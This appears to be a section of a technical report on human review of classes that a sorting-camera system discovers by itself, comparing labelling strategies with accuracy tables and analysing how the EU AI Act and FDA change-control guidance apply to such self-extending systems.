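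The table gives accuracy on new classes, with 500 labels chosen over five rounds. The column for uncertain images shows results for a standard method that picks the images with the highest entropy.

| Collection | No new labels | Random images | Most uncertain images | Adaptive-Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 56.8% | 60.0% | 55.2% | 66.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 58.1% | 68.9% | 60.9% | 76.5% |
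| Birds | 41.2% | 60.6% | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| Cars | 14.1% | 35.1% | 31.4% | 39.3% |

At 10 seconds each, 500 labels take about 83 minutes, a small effort for a gain of 25 points on birds and cars. On those two collections, labelling randomly chosen images achieved at least three-quarters of the gain, so having some human labels mattered more than choosing them cleverly. Choosing the images the model was least certain about was worse than choosing at random on all four collections, and on CIFAR-100 it was worse for the new classes than adding no labels.

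Random choice would do far worse on the sorting camera. More than half of the random picks in the CIFAR-100 and car tests came from new classes, but 100 random images from the camera's buffer would include only one or two from new classes. The camera therefore needs to cluster the images first and then sample from each cluster. The accuracy figures are also somewhat doubtful, because Ma and colleagues allow any pairing between the system's classes and the true ones, which can hide a false class. Their tests also used only correct labels, whereas real reviewers may make mistakes.

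Active selection, in which the system chooses what the reviewer sees, sometimes brings no benefit. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) tested human corrections to a detector of faulty products in 15 product categories and found no significant difference between active selection and passive review in any of them. The corrections usually helped, but the detector made up only 61% of its initial shortfall on pills after an average of 77 reviews, and about half on screws after 90 rounds. Simple random sampling is a reasonable starting point, and a builder should keep some of it even when using active selection. A planted cluster can be so tight that the model has high confidence on every image in it, and a system that showed reviewers only uncertain images would miss the whole cluster.

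### Reviewing groups instead of single images

*OpenGCD* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) puts human review after clustering, so it comes closest to having a person approve clusters in the loop. The system rejects images it doesn't recognise and groups them with a version of k-means that also uses stored, labelled examples of the known classes, so images rejected by mistake can return to their own class. An engineer then removes images that don't fit from each remaining cluster, adds or deletes clusters if the number is wrong, and names the final clusters. The classifier learns the new classes only after this review.

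Gao and colleagues compared correcting clusters with labelling every image separately. After all the new classes in CIFAR-100 had arrived, the classifier's accuracy was 50.4% with corrected clusters and 50.9% with separate labels. On bird images, after two rounds of new classes, it was 45.9% with corrected clusters and 47.7% with separate labels. Reviewing clusters therefore lowered accuracy only slightly. The researchers expect it to save much labour, but they did not measure working time.

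The saving depends on how good the clusters are. Gao and colleagues combine accuracy on known and new classes into one score, which is zero if either accuracy is zero. In the first round, one version of the system scored 85.1% on CIFAR-10, 54.2% on CIFAR-100 and 23.8% on the bird dataset. An engineer given the bird clusters would have to rebuild many of them, and a quick look at five images would not be enough.

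Questions that draw more information from each answer can also save reviewers time. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Picking the odd one out from ten pictures can carry up to $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, and suits a search for planted images. *Beyond Labels* (2026) reports that ranking or selection questions reduced the number of interactions by up to 85% compared with ordinary labelling, in tests with simulated annotators that drew on human data.

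After approving a class, a person can help search the camera's logs for members that the detector missed. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026) describes a search for rare categories in which a user labels ten images per round, for up to 25 rounds. The method aims to find many varied examples of the category. At 10 seconds an image, labelling for all 25 rounds would take about 42 minutes. These tests also used true labels in place of a user.

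A language model can do part of this work. *GLEAN* (2025) uses one to guide category discovery and to write a name and description for each new category. A descriptive name is more useful to a reviewer than "class 47", but it can also influence their judgment. If the system calls a group of crushed bottles "folded plastic sheets", the reviewer may look for reasons to agree. It is safer to have the reviewer name the group before seeing the model's name. The language model's feedback doesn't replace human review, because the model may make the same mistakes as the encoder.

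### Which systems the EU rules cover

The European Union's AI Act requires some human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas including hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the laws in Annex I and needs a safety assessment by an outside body.

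A regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, amended these rules. Under it, systems used solely for quality control, convenience or similar purposes are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The high-risk rules would therefore probably not cover a camera that only sorts bottles from cans, but they might cover one that stops the line when it sees a hazardous object.

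The amendments also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A builder whose camera is a safety component of a machine will have to follow those requirements.

The amendments left the text of Articles 14 and 15 as it was but delayed both.

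| Systems | Articles 14 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of a use in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because of a product law in Annex I, where the Act applies directly | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended text doesn't specify whether a class the system adds by itself counts as a change in its design. A builder could argue that the design is the loop, which hasn't changed, while an authority could reply that a system sold with 10 classes is a different system once it has 12.

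Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act, which makes the new wording easier to follow, but the official version remains authoritative.

### What Articles 14 and 15 require

Article 14 requires providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it.

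Article 14 does not require a person to approve each discovered class. It requires confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally check a match before anyone acts on it. Whether alarms alone would satisfy the article for a system that adds classes is open to interpretation. One argument against relying on alarms alone is that the article requires people to be able to interpret the output correctly, and nobody can properly interpret "class 47" until a person has looked at what it contains.

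Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For systems that keep learning after release, providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations (feedback loops). Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning).

Both duties seem to fit the loop closely, but two points need interpretation. The phrase "input for future operations" can naturally be read to include pseudo-labels, since they are outputs that later become training data. The Act defines training data by their use in fitting a system's learnable parameters, so buffered images qualify once the system trains a classifier on them, even though nobody collected them for that purpose. A provider might argue that averaging features into a prototype is different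 from fitting parameters, but this argument looks weak because the average determines what the system accepts.

Under the 2026 amendments, a system that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The introduction to the amendments limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers, so a declaration that dealt with software flaws but ignored poisoning would presumably not be enough. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act also does not replace the duty to deal with feedback loops if that duty belongs to robustness rather than cybersecurity, as its place in Article 15 suggests.

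### Whether the EU rules allow an unforeseen class

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines a change as substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

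The amendments didn't change Article 43(4)'s exception for learning systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change to such a system and its performance isn't a substantial modification if it was "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and the technical documentation describes it. The delayed dates don't cover the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice, it probably has little effect until the requirements that an assessment checks also apply.

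The text doesn't settle whether a class nobody foresaw counts as a predetermined change. A provider could argue that it determined the mechanism in advance, including the class-creation rule, limits and tests, and that each new class is a result of that mechanism. Systems that keep learning always produce details nobody could list beforehand, so an exception that required such a list would be of little use for them.

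However, the article also requires the provider to predetermine changes in performance. A provider can set a maximum loss of accuracy on known classes, but can't state in advance how well the system will recognise a class that nobody has seen. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes the permitted learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Better recognition of bottles fits that description, but recognising a new kind of object and treating it differently looks more like a new function.

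CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, offers an interpretation between these two. Under this interpretation, online learning can fall within the exception if the provider anticipated and assessed the changes and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The paper calls for clearer guidance even on routine retraining with new data of the same kind when it may shift performance between groups of people. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when the paper appeared in June 2026.

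On that reading, a discovered class is most likely to count as planned if the documentation limits what any class may do. A provider could state the maximum number of classes, the decisions they may affect, the lowest acceptable accuracy on known classes, and who approves activation. A class that only appears in a report would easily fit such limits. Even without the exception, it may not be a substantial modification, since it might not affect compliance or purpose. A class that changes how the system ranks job applicants would be much harder to defend.

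In another CERRE example, a hospital system receives an update that is harmless by itself, but its scores feed other systems that now receive inputs outside their tested range. A new class could do the same to any program that expects a fixed list of classes. CERRE also counts changes to human oversight among those that may alter a system's risks. A provider whose system was assessed with people approving every cluster might therefore need a new assessment if it later switched to having them review alarms.

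### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that works as a medical device, and a manufacturer often needs new authorisation before making a significant change. Since 2022, a federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application.

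The FDA explains what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, first issued in final form in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes should keep the device within its intended use, and the manufacturer must be able to verify and validate them. A plan may include changes that software makes automatically. The guidance gives the agency's current thinking and isn't binding, but manufacturers must comply with the underlying law.

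The guidance doesn't discuss classes that a device discovers by itself, so applying it to the loop again takes interpretation, though the answer is clearer than in the EU. Suppose a device recognises three conditions on chest X-rays and forms a cluster from a fourth pattern. The manufacturer can't have described that specific class in the plan. It also can't validate the class without images whose diagnosis doctors have established, and the loop has none. Reporting the new pattern to doctors might also take the device beyond its intended use.

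A plan could more plausibly name the conditions that the manufacturer expects to add and the test on human-labelled data that each must pass before activation. The loop would then help find examples, and doctors would decide what they showed. A device that only recorded unfamiliar patterns for the manufacturer to study would raise fewer difficulties under the guidance, because the authorised output that doctors see would not change.
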